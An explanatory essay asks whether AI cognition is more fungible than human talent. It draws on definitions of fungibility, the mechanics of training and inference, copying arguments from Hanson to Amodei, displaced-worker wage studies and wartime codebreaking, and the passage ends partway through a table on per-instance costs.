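# Copying and Retargeting AI Systems: Is AI Cognition More Fungible Than Human Talent?

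## What fungibility means and how AI models run

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a large file of numbers that computers use to read, reason, write and plan. Whoever holds the file can copy it, give each session different instructions, train the model further, and run it on more or fewer chips. Some writers conclude that AI cognition, the intellectual work these models do, is more fungible than human talent, and that it gives whoever holds it an unusually flexible source of power. Whether they are right depends on what "fungible" means and which part of an AI system it describes.

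### Two senses of the word

Lawyers and traders use the strict sense. New York's commercial code, in the New York State Senate's *General Definitions*, counts goods as fungible if any unit is, by nature or trade custom, "the equivalent of any other like unit", or if the parties agree to treat the units as equivalent. A warehouse that stores wheat for ten farmers can therefore mix the grain in one silo and return the right weight to each farmer without tracking whose kernels are whose. The kernels differ, but traders have decided that the differences don't matter for their purposes, so even strict fungibility is partly a convention.

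Students of international relations use the word more loosely, for capabilities that carry over from one policy field to another. *Power and International Relations*, by the political scientist David Baldwin, defines it as the ease with which power resources useful in one "issue-area" (trade, say, or defence) can be used in others. A power resource is roughly anything that helps one actor get another to do what it otherwise would not. Money in a market economy is the standard case, because the same euro can buy a car, a meal or a haircut. Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics*, published decades earlier in 1979, suggested ranking power resources by fungibility. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises would rank high, and hula hoops and two-headed goats low. On this view, no political power resource is nearly as fungible as money, though Robert Art,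 another political scientist, thought military force more fungible than Baldwin allowed.

Something can easily be fungible in the strict sense but not the loose one, or the reverse. First-class stamps are interchangeable but do only one job, whereas a good handyman does many jobs but can't simply be swapped for another. An argument that starts from identical AI copies and concludes that AI power is flexible therefore needs further premises, because it moves from the strict sense to the loose one.

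### Four tests

Fungibility can be broken into four tests. Interchangeability, the strict sense, means that any unit can replace any other without loss. Range is the variety of jobs a resource can do. Switching cost is the time, money and lost performance of moving it from one job to another. Adjustable quantity is how readily the holder can get more of the resource when the work grows, or shed some when the work shrinks.

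A resource can have many possible uses and still be too slow to switch between them when it matters, so range should be kept separate from the difficulty of switching. In one of Baldwin's examples, planes loaded with nuclear bombs may be worse than useless in a crisis that calls for conventional ones, if the crew has no time to unload and reload. The planes can fly either mission, but they can't be reloaded in time for the one that is needed.

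Strictly speaking, the test of quantity does not measure fungibility. Baldwin insists that fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount of a resource, not of varying amounts. A rich person can buy more than a poor person, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's. The test still belongs on the list because much of AI's appeal lies in the prospect of running ten sessions today and ten thousand tomorrow. Scoring it separately prevents readers from mistaking a plentiful resource for a versatile one.

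Four familiar resources show how independent the tests are. The scores are rough judgements.

| Resource | Interchangeable units | Range of uses | Switching cost | Adjustable quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Very wide, wherever there is a market | Close to zero | Limited: the holder must earn or borrow more |
| Crude oil | Within a grade | Moderate: fuels and chemicals | Low before refining, high after | Stocks: days or weeks. New fields: years |
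| A tank | Within a model | Narrow | Low between combat tasks, prohibitive beyond them | Slow: factories need months or years |
| A surgeon | No | Narrow at full skill, wide at lower skill | Years of retraining for another specialty | Very slow: training takes a decade or more |

Some accounts make oil seem more fungible than it appears in the table. Baldwin remarks that the owner of a petroleum field has little trouble converting it into a factory. That is true, but the owner does it by selling the field and buying the factory, so the flexibility really belongs to money. An owner who cannot sell because of an embargo can use the oil only as fuel and chemical feedstock. The claim about AI is mostly about direct redeployment, where the holder gives the same model a different job without selling it.

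The tank passes the strict test about as well as oil does, but it badly fails the test of range. Baldwin notes that tanks, bombs, allies and even money become liabilities in some situations, and that an arsenal that deters one country may start an arms race with another.

The surgeon is the hardest to score because so much depends on the required standard of work. A heart surgeon could take over a general practitioner's clinic tomorrow and would do some of the work well and some of it poorly. The switch would take almost no time, but performance would drop considerably, and closing the gap would take years. Asking whether a skilled mind of any kind can switch to new work is therefore not very useful unless we specify the standard that work has to meet.

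### Training and weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of a connection is called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, until the network has picked up patterns that nobody wrote in by hand (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is a long list of numbers that people in the field call "the weights", although strictly a few of them are other kinds of parameters.

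Pre-training is the most computationally intensive stage. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any particular task.

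After pre-training, a model can be fine-tuned, which means training it further on a narrower body of data or tasks and so changing its weights. For example, a developer might continue training a general model on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning uses far less computing than pre-training, but preparing the data and checking the results often takes a lot of human labour. It is also very common. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for Congress, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family of models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the end of 2025.

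### Inference, tokens and context

Inference means running the finished model to do work. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unbelievable" might be split into three. The model takes in the tokens so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a sequence of eleven tokens takes eleven passes through the same weights. Inference does not change the weights, so a model that has held a million conversations has the same weights it had when training ended.

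Everything specific to the current job therefore has to be in the context, which consists of the instructions, documents and earlier exchanges available to the model as it works. The hardware keeps a running record of the context called the KV (key-value) cache. For each token, the model's attention heads (the parts that carry information from earlier positions to later ones) compute a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information itself. For each later token, the model computes a query, compares it with the stored keys and retrieves the values whose keys match best.

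Beckmann and Butlin use Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion parameters, as an example. To predict what follows token 101, it draws on 64,000 separate channels (8 heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. The model stores a key and a value for every head and layer, so each token of context adds 8 × 80 × 128 × 2, or 163,840, numbers to the cache. At two bytes per number, a common format, that comes to about a third of a gigabyte per thousand tokens. The model's weights take about 140 gigabytes, but many conversations can share one copy of them, while each conversation needs its own cache.

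When a session ends, the context is lost unless someone has saved it. Developers address this with extra software, often called scaffolding, that lets a model write notes to a file, search a database or use a web browser. A model that uses such tools to work towards a goal over many steps is called an AI agent.

### Accelerators and instances

Running a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, most of which can happen at the same time. Accelerators are chips suited to this work, which ordinary processors do poorly. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialized, giving up generality for speed and efficiency on the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. Both depend on fast memory close to the processor to avoid delays in getting data. The weights and the caches share this limited memory. "Compute" is the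 general word for the capacity that this hardware provides.

An instance, as the term is used here, is one running session of a model, with its own instructions and context. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model for a time, from the virtual instance, the model as it runs through a single conversation. The two do not correspond one-to-one. One GPU can process many conversations in parallel, and a single conversation can run one step on a server in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California without the user noticing.

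Some services also change the model partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to a slower one that reasons at greater length. Philosophers disagree about what persists through the change. David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the user talks to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory. On that account, the entity can survive a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin hold that the virtual instance ends with the change because the stream of cached information ends too. Their disagreement rests on an engineering fact that also matters for fungibility: a new model can take over the text of a conversation, but generally not the cache that the old model built from it.

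### Four things called "AI cognition"

*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, reports six framings of an AI "self": weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the system together with its surroundings. Those framings suit questions of identity, but how readily cognition moves between uses depends mainly on four components: the weights, the running instances, the compute they run on, and the working knowledge that builds up in context.

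The weights, the compute and the context can belong to different people or companies. A developer may hold the weights, rent the compute from a cloud company, and sell access to a customer whose private documents fill the context. With a closed model, the customer can use as many instances as it can pay for but never gets the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but they need chips to run it. So "whoever holds AI cognition" may not refer to any one person or company.

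Weights and compute also score differently on the four tests. Two copies of the same weights are identical in every digit, which two batches of wheat or oil never are. But weights do nothing on their own, and changing them requires more training. Compute is interchangeable between chips of the same type and less so across types, and its quantity depends on factories and power supplies.

Instances start out interchangeable if they have the same weights and context. They may still answer the same question differently, because the software picks each token partly by chance, but any given answer is as likely from one instance as from another. They become less interchangeable as each takes in different material.

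The working knowledge an agent builds up during a task is its least fungible part. An agent that has spent two days in a company's software will have learned which tests are unreliable and which module developers are afraid to change. A new instance with the same weights has none of this knowledge. The operator can copy the agent's whole context, including the cache, to another instance of the same model, whereas nobody can copy an employee's memory. But if the operator moves the work to a different model, they can transfer only the text, and the new model must read it from the beginning.

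## The argument that AI cognition is more fungible than human talent

The idea that copying makes machine workers more flexible than human ones is older than language models. The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of it in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He asked what would happen if engineers learned to scan a human brain and run it as software before anyone learned to build a human-level AI. An "upload" would be a working model of one person's brain. Its makers would need to understand the brain's small parts but not how the whole brain thinks, much as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works.

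Hanson's main example is a contract lawyer. A human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, but a copy of an uploaded lawyer can start work at once. The copy can take out a loan to buy the computer it runs on and repay it from its wages. Hanson expected copying to continue until lawyers' wages had fallen close to the lowest wage any such upload would accept, by which time a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of one person. He also suggested copying whole teams that work well together. Training would come to resemble the software business, with a large initial cost that a family of copies recovers by charging more than each copy costs to run.

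Nearly all of this concerns multiplying workers rather than moving them to other work. Copying a contract lawyer produces another contract lawyer, and when a trade has no trained uploads, Hanson has a copy borrow money and learn the trade as a person would. He remarks that in most jobs people learn mainly by watching and working with colleagues. So uploads are highly interchangeable and their quantity is easy to adjust, but their switching costs look similar to those of humans. Uploads also decide for themselves whether to make copies. Hanson thought it might be especially unwise to treat them as property, whereas the modern argument is about a holder who owns or rents the AI and tells it what to do.

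### From copied people to copied models

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the argument to AI systems that programmers build from scratch. By his estimates, a human needs nine months of gestation and two or three decades to become productive, and raising an American child to 18 costs between $216,000 and $252,000. Copying a digital mind would cost nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it. Sotala also suggested that a mind that had mastered a skill might package it as a module and give it to all the others, so they wouldn't have to train for it themselves. This would work only if skills can be separated cleanly from the rest of the mind, and Sotala says that most of the advantages he lists depend on minds being easy enough to modify.

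In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) mainly discuss what society would owe to digital minds, but they also point out that exact reproduction makes replacement easy. An operator can delete one mind and immediately run a copy of the newest edition on the same hardware. This suggests a kind of flexibility in which no individual mind has to learn anything. A computer can run an AI accountant in the morning and an AI engineer in the afternoon, provided that somebody has already trained the engineer.

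In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei applied these ideas to the likely successors of today's language models. He defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. Its owner could reuse the hardware that trained it to run millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned for particular jobs. In January 2026, he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, which could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, physical technology, relationship building and statecraft.

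Amodei qualifies this very broad claim about range. He compares intelligence to an air force's pilots, since hiring more of them helps little once there are no planes left for them to fly. He also expects slow experiments, missing data and legal constraints to hold powerful AI back at first.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagined Google with a million AI equivalents of its most celebrated engineers, including their judgement and unwritten know-how. A company could also copy a small team with a record of success, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and put it on a thousand projects at once. Because thousands of copies share the cost of training, the company could afford to give them expertise that would be too expensive to give one employee, such as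 doctorates in every relevant field and detailed knowledge of all its systems. Patel called the essay casual speculation and was only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

None of these writers was describing the models people use now. Hanson wrote about emulated people, Sotala about emulated people and future human-level AI, and Shulman and Bostrom about future digital minds in general. Amodei and Patel wrote about future AI that can do almost any intellectual job, and Patel explicitly excluded GPT-5 and emulated people.

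This affects how much of the argument applies to actual models. Copying an upload also copies decades of work experience, whereas a new instance of a language model has only its weights and whatever is in its context. Amodei and Patel also had no need to show that a system could switch jobs on instruction, because the systems they discuss can do almost any job by definition. With actual models, someone has to check that ability task by task.

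### Ten thousand analysts in a month

To test the argument, suppose a foreign power suddenly bans exports of a family of industrial chemicals. A government that relies on those exports needs to know which of its factories, hospitals and waterworks use the chemicals, how long stocks will last, and what could replace them. Few of its officials know anything about the subject. The government wants 10,000 competent analysts on the problem within a month. "Competent" here means a senior official would accept their memos about as often as those of an experienced human analyst.

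The government could borrow staff from other ministries, hire consultants and train them all. Or it could run 10,000 instances of a model, give each one a few companies to investigate, and train the model further if it keeps getting the chemistry wrong.

Quantity would probably not be the obstacle. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) roughly estimated that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a human one. When they counted the tokens GPT-5 needs to finish software tasks that take people an hour, they got 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval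 from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Ten thousand analysts would take up about 0.14% of the median figure, or 2.5% of the lowest. Capacity has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year.

AI also looks cheaper. Denain and his co-authors estimated that an hour's worth of debugging would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. Ten thousand analysts working 160 hours each would work 1.6 million hours in total. If analysis cost the same as debugging, the government would pay $1.6 million to $16 million for the AI, compared with $80 million to $160 million for people. However, the estimate of the number of digital workers covers only tasks that the models can already do, and the government doesn't know in advance which tasks those are when the problem is unfamiliar.

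### The six premises

None of these essays sets out the argument in full, but together they supply the parts.

1. Human talent is slow to multiply and move. The government can transfer a thousand tax inspectors by Monday, but they won't understand chemical supply chains by then, and new experts take years to train.

2. A holder can duplicate a trained model cheaply and run it many times over. After the first analyst, each additional one costs only the computing it uses. Patel expects an extra copy of a top engineer to cost pennies.

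3. One model can change tasks by instruction. The government gives the model a description of the problem and some documents, and leaves the weights alone. A model that was summarising benefit claims yesterday can start on chemicals today.

4. Where instruction fails, further training is quick, and all copies share its cost. If teaching the model industrial chemistry costs $1 million, that comes to $100 for each of the 10,000 analysts. Human trainees can share a lecturer, but each of them still has to spend the time learning.

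5. A holder can shift compute between uses. Amodei's example is hardware that moves from training a model to running it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025), part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, has a leading company running about a million superintelligent copies on 6% of its compute by the end of 2027, with 35% going to experiments and 20% to generating training data. The premise is that the company could change those shares quickly if its priorities changed.

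6. Extra instances add useful work. Ten thousand analysts have to find out more than one thousand would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, leans heavily on this premise in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where hundreds of millions of AIs turn to AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

These premises are supposed to imply that a holder of AI can redirect cognition faster and on a larger scale than a holder of human talent.

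Erdil and Besiroglu formalize some of this reasoning in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* (2025). Let T be the compute a developer uses to train a model and I the compute used to run it. They assume that twice as many copies produce twice as much output, so output equals g(T) × I, where g(T) measures how productive training has made each unit of running compute. They also assume that a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of x can keep output the same by raising running compute by a factor of x^c, where c is a constant.

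Setting x equal to T then gives an output of g(1) × I × T^c. A company that doubles its chips can double both I and T, so its output grows by a factor of 2^(1+c). Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, doubling the chips would yield about four times the output.

People have no equivalent, because a better course for one student does not automatically improve all the others. But the result depends on the strongest form of premise 6, in which the ten-thousandth analyst adds as much as the first, and Erdil and Besiroglu themselves call that assumption unrealistic. They also say that the tradeoff between training and running compute usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. The result gives a reason to expect large holders of AI to get more out of each chip, but it doesn't show how fungible that capacity is, such as how easily they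 can move the chips from chemicals to tax fraud.

### A weak and a strong conclusion

The weak conclusion is that AI cognition is more fungible than human talent, and the strong conclusion is that it is nearly as fungible as money. The premises must establish different things to support each conclusion.

| Premise | More fungible than talent | Nearly as fungible as money |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talent is slow to multiply and move | Essential | Irrelevant |
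| 2. Copying is cheap | Needed for scale | Needed |
| 3. Models change tasks by instruction | Needed on many tasks, unless retraining fills the gap | Needed on nearly all tasks, with little loss of quality |
| 4. Further training is quick and shared | Needed where instruction fails; weeks are quick enough | Can fill only a few gaps, because weeks are too slow |
| 5. Compute moves between uses | Needed for scale; some delay is acceptable | Needed, with almost no delay or loss |
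| 6. Extra instances add useful work | Needed for scale, to some degree | Needed in most of the places a holder might send them |

The weak conclusion only compares AI with human talent, so it can hold even if retargeting AI is much slower than hoped. A model that needs three weeks of further training to handle industrial chemistry is still ready much sooner than a person who needs a degree. The claim about fungibility alone requires only that human talent is slow to bring to a new task and that there is one reasonably fast way to change the model's task, whether by instruction or by training. The words "on a larger scale" add the requirements of cheap copying, movable compute and useful extra instances. The weak conclusion is most vulnerable at premise 1. If a government can assemble experienced people from universities and industry within a month, AI should be compared with that month rather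 than with the years it takes to raise and educate someone.

Premise 1 is irrelevant to the strong conclusion, because even good evidence that people are slow to retrain cannot show that AI resembles money. The strong conclusion requires switching costs close to zero across a very wide range of work, so each kind of task that needs its own data, training and checking counts against it.

AI cognition could be highly fungible even if each extra instance adds less than the one before, because money has diminishing returns too. The second billion spent on a vaccine usually buys less than the first, but money is still very fungible because its owner can spend the second billion on roads. AI capacity would be similarly fungible if a government could finish using it for work on chemicals, turn it to drug-resistant infections the next month, and then to a banking panic, losing almost nothing at each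 change. Even that would be fungibility only among intellectual tasks, and getting from there to power in many domains takes a further step.

Patel comes closest to the strong conclusion when he writes that firms will turn capital into compute and compute into the equivalent of their best people. But the first step is a purchase, so its flexibility comes from the money, as with the oil field. Only the second step, turning the same compute into whatever kind of talent the firm needs, is about AI.

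Patel's essay also gives a reason to doubt that the second half will be frictionless. He expects copies to specialise heavily in function, unwritten know-how and complex skills. He also thinks that once labour is easy to copy, companies will compete on industry-specific knowledge and data. In his example, General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it. The government in the chemicals case could have the same problem if the facts it needs are in several thousand companies' private inventories.

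## How far human talent can be moved and multiplied

Premise 1 claims that new experts take years to train and that existing experts are slow to move to different work. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. In the United States, a general surgeon typically spends four years at college, four at medical school and five in a hospital residency, and a heart surgeon usually trains for another two or three years. A physicist with a doctorate has spent about ten years in higher education, and a lawyer seven. A country that runs short of surgeons this year can't fix the shortage by training new ones until well into the 2030s.

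The second claim is harder to assess, because an expert who changes fields rarely starts from zero. A heart surgeon who wants to become a family doctor can skip medical school but would normally need another residency of about three years. How much skill carries over varies from move to move, and economists have mostly tried to measure it through wages.

### What workers lose when they lose their jobs

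The classic evidence comes from people who had little choice about changing jobs. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) followed the quarterly earnings of a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986. They compared 9,568 people who left a firm after at least six years there with 14,028 who stayed with theirs. To separate layoffs from resignations and dismissals for poor work, they concentrated on firms that had shrunk by more than 30% from their peak in the late 1970s. Six years after leaving such a firm, workers still earned 25% less than they could have expected if they had kept their jobs. Their earnings showed little sign of recovery after the third year.

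Manufacturing workers who left manufacturing lost 38%, while those who found a new job in the same industry lost 20% and those who moved to a different manufacturing industry lost 18%. If the losses came mainly from industry knowledge going to waste, the workers who stayed in their industry should have lost the least. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that a large part of the loss came from something about the relationship with the old employer, but they couldn't tell what.

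In *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, Moore and Scott-Clayton (2025) found that Ohio workers who lost their jobs between 2002 and 2008 had long-run earnings 22% below what they would otherwise have been. The Pennsylvania result was therefore not peculiar to the 1980s. They attribute a quarter of the loss to old employers having paid more than others would for the same worker. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) estimated that share at 17% for Washington state during the Great Recession. They attributed more than half of the fall in wages to the loss of good matches, jobs in which a worker was worth unusually much to that particular employer.

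Earnings losses also vary widely around the average. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found that people who spent little or no time out of work after a mass layoff lost nothing on average, while those who were jobless for a long time had large and lasting losses. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, found that a minority of workers with catastrophic losses accounted for much of the average loss after firm closures in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. Their fuller paper, *Adjusters and Casualties* (2025), compares people of the same age, sex and education who lost jobs at the same firm. Those with small losses had quickly switched industry, occupation and especially region.

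A pay cut after a layoff is a poor measure of what an organisation loses when it moves a valued employee to new work. That employee keeps the same employer and salary and doesn't go through months of unemployment, so in this respect the layoff studies exaggerate the loss. But they could also understate it, because a laid-off worker can look for a job that suits their existing skills, while a tax inspector whom the government assigns to chemical supply chains can't.

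### Skills that carry over

A better measure would separate the change of work from the change of employer. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, came close by asking how similar the old and new occupations were. (The *Journal of Labor Economics* published a later version in 2010.) They took surveys in which German employees reported which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, teaching or planning, and used the answers to calculate a distance between each pair of 64 occupations. If q_j and r_j are the shares of workers in two occupations who do task j, then

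distance = 1 − Σ q_j r_j / √(Σ q_j² × Σ r_j²).

The distance is 0 if the two occupations have the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Suppose there are only two tasks, analysing and repairing. If 90% of workers in one occupation analyse and 10% repair, and the shares in another are 80% and 20%, the distance between them is about 0.01. If the second occupation's shares were 10% and 90%, the distance would be 0.78. In the real data, paper processing and printing were almost identical, with a distance of 0.002, and the longest move was between banking and unskilled construction work.

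Gathmann and Schönberg then matched these distances to the job histories of West German men from 1975 to 2001. The men moved to similar occupations far more often than if they had chosen at random, and their moves got shorter as they gained experience, most of all among university graduates. The estimated wage loss for a graduate who lost his job after ten years in an occupation was 12.3% if he found work in a similar occupation and 30.1% if he had to take a very different one.

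The estimates behind those two figures separate two sources of loss. Each year in an occupation added about 1% to a graduate's pay through knowledge useful only in that occupation, and about 2.3% through skill at its tasks. A graduate who changes occupation after ten years therefore loses about 10 points from the first source. He also loses part of the 23 points from the second, about 2 points in a short move and about 20 in a long one. Gathmann and Schönberg regard the totals as lower bounds because the totals omit the value of having found an occupation that suits him. They also assume that skill carries over in proportion to the similarity between occupations, which may be wrong for jobs where one missing skill is enough to ruin the work.

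They concluded that skills are more portable than economists had thought, which counts against the blunt version of premise 1. Moving an experienced person to a neighbouring field takes some time and effort, but far less than training a new person.

Researchers also seem to do less well when they change direction. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* reports that the impact of scientists' work declines as they move further from what they studied before. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and thought the paper neglected the benefits of changing direction.

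### Codebreakers and physicists in wartime

The Second World War is a better guide than wages to what happens when a government urgently wants experts to do something new and is willing to pay for it. In 1939, Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, had 35 officer-grade staff and 133 subordinates. At its wartime peak, its official complement was 8,902, about 53 times the 1939 total, or roughly one doubling a year for five or six years.

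The first recruits came through personal contacts. As war approached, the agency's head, Alastair Denniston, dined at several Oxford and Cambridge colleges, and a number of dons promised to attend a training course, according to a colleague quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Bletchley Park*. He invited mathematicians as well as the humanities scholars the agency usually hired. One of the mathematicians, Alan Turing, reported to the agency's wartime headquarters at Bletchley Park the day after Britain declared war. By January 1940 the codebreakers were reading some wartime messages enciphered on the German Enigma machine, with the help of methods from Polish mathematicians.

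The British Academy's list of humanities scholars who worked at Bletchley and similar units includes many classicists. The non-academics there included poets, novelists, politicians and insurance agents. The Admiralty drew on a similar mix. Churchill College's *Cambridge Alumni for Codebreakers event 2022* (2022) mentions Patrick Beesley, a history graduate who tracked submarines from 1941, and Patrick Blackett, who studied mathematics and physics and became the navy's director of operational research.

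Some of these recruits changed the kind of work they did less than it seems. Classicists spend their careers reconstructing the meaning of damaged texts in difficult languages, which is fairly similar to making sense of a partly deciphered message. The recruits were also some of the ablest people in the country, so their success is weak evidence about what an average official could do.

Academics alone could not have staffed an agency of nearly 9,000 people either. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) argues that the popular picture of eccentric academics improvising fits only the early period. Under wartime pressure, the agency came to resemble a factory, with finely divided labour and machines at the bottlenecks. A separate interception service of about 10,000 people supplied it with messages, and one large listening station employed some 1,300 operators. Britain multiplied its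 few experts by breaking their work into pieces, many of which other people could learn quickly, rather than by turning thousands of people into experts.

The United States moved its scientists on a larger scale. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost $2 billion and employed 130,000 people, by Smith's figures. Vannevar Bush directed the government's wartime research office. In *Science: The Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, reissued by the National Science Foundation (NSF 2023), he wrote that many leaders of radar development had been exploring the atomic nucleus before the war. They had moved to a different problem within physics and were good enough at it to lead the work.

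When Bush's report came out, Time magazine summarised its warning that nearly all the country's scientists had gone into work on weapons, drugs and gadgets, and had done virtually no basic research during the war. The country had also stopped training young scientists. Bush's group estimated that 167,000 more scientists and doctors would have got degrees without the war. So the government got its experts quickly partly by reducing the number it would have later.

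### Individuals and organisations

All this supports comparing the time it takes to retarget AI with the time it takes to assemble experienced people, rather than to train them. In the chemicals case, the government can hire or borrow chemists, so it can switch from tax to chemicals within a month even if none of its tax inspectors could make that switch themselves.

Hiring takes money, so part of this flexibility comes from money, as it did for the owner of the oil field. It still belongs in the comparison, because a government that rents a model is also spending money and wants to know whether hiring or renting would get the chemicals work done sooner and better for the same budget.

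Organisations differ in how well they can recruit experts. In the report that NSF reissued, Bush complained that the government's procedures for recruiting, classifying and paying scientists put it at a severe disadvantage against industry and universities. Experts must also agree to come. A large labour market helps a lot, because an employer with many candidates can usually find someone whose last job was close to the new one.

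Hiring can't create experts. Suppose that 50,000 people in the country know enough about industrial chemicals to become competent analysts within a month. A government could probably hire 50 of them, or one in a thousand, with a good salary and some phone calls, but to hire 10,000 it would have to attract one in five. Many of those people already work for chemical companies, hospitals and waterworks coping with the same embargo, so hiring them would make the problem worse there.

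Reassigning people in a chain, with chemists moving to the ministry and engineers replacing them, spreads the shortage without removing it. If Gathmann and Schönberg's estimates are right, everyone who changes occupation also loses the knowledge that was useful only in their old one.

### The benchmark

Human talent scores differently on the four tests depending on who is moving it. These scores are rough judgements, like the earlier ones for money and oil.

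| Test | One expert | A large organisation | A country, within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable units | No | Partly, if it divides the work into standard jobs | Partly, for standard jobs |
| Range of uses | Narrow at full skill | As wide as the skills it can hire | Wide, but limited to skills its people already have |
| Switching cost | Modest for a similar field, years for a distant one | Weeks or months, if the experts exist | The work those experts leave undone |
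| Adjustable quantity | Longer hours only | High for small numbers, at other employers' expense | Close to fixed for experts, much higher for work people can learn quickly |

The low score for interchangeability is not purely a defect, since colleagues who think differently can catch each other's mistakes.

AI should be compared with the middle column when one organisation needs a few dozen experts, and with the right-hand column when it needs thousands or when everyone needs the same experts at once. A government that needs 50 analysts could have experienced chemists start within weeks. A model would have to do better than them, and many governments would be right to prefer the chemists. A government that needs 10,000 analysts would soon run out of chemists and have to use people from more distant fields, so a model could be noticeably worse than a good chemist and still be better than the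 ten-thousandth person recruited.

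## Copying a model and running many instances

According to Premise 2, duplicating a trained model costs very little, and running the duplicates is cheap too. The first claim is true. A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which a 100-gigabit-per-second data-centre link can move in about 80 seconds, far less time than it takes to educate a person. The second claim needs more care, because each instance occupies expensive hardware for as long as it runs.

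### From a file to working instances

Before a model can run, an operator has to load its weights into the fast memory of one or more accelerators. The processors then read the weights again for every new token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates what it takes to run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory. The memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. With only one user, the rack would have to read all 500 gigabytes for every token it generated.

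Operators avoid this waste by batching, or serving many conversations at once. The processors read the weights once and apply them to the next token of every conversation in the batch. Each conversation adds only its own cache, the running record of its context. For a conversation of about 8,500 tokens, Kimi's cache takes up 0.28 gigabytes, about 1/1,800 the size of the weights.

Serving a request has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model takes in the whole prompt in parallel and builds the cache, and the speed of the processors sets the pace. In the second, decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and the pace usually depends on how fast the memory can deliver data. Operators overlap the two, so that one batch's prefill keeps the processors busy while another batch's decoding keeps the memory busy. For B conversations, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output,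 Epoch's idealised time for a full cycle is

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B.

The 869 comes almost entirely from rereading the weights, which takes the same time however many conversations share it. The rack takes 0.87 seconds to produce 1,000 tokens for one conversation, and 1.3 seconds to produce 1,000 tokens for each of 869 conversations, or 869,000 in total. Each user waits 50% longer, but the rack's output per second rises almost 600-fold. Past that point the processors are fully busy, so adding users slows everyone down without raising total output.

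The first instance on a rack is extremely expensive, the next few hundred are nearly free, and after that the operator needs another rack. Longer contexts fill the rack sooner. With 25,000 tokens of input per conversation instead of 8,000, it is full at about 130 conversations. Real racks also run below their rated speed. When Epoch compared its model with 111 test runs, the processors seemed to reach about 65% of their rated speed and the memory only 30%.

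### What one more instance costs

If training a model costs F and its holder runs N instances at a cost of c each, then

average cost per instance = F/N + c.

Suppose training a model costs $500 million and running one instance costs $3,000 a month. Both numbers are invented, though leading models do cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

| Instances run for a month | Share of training cost | Running cost | Average cost |
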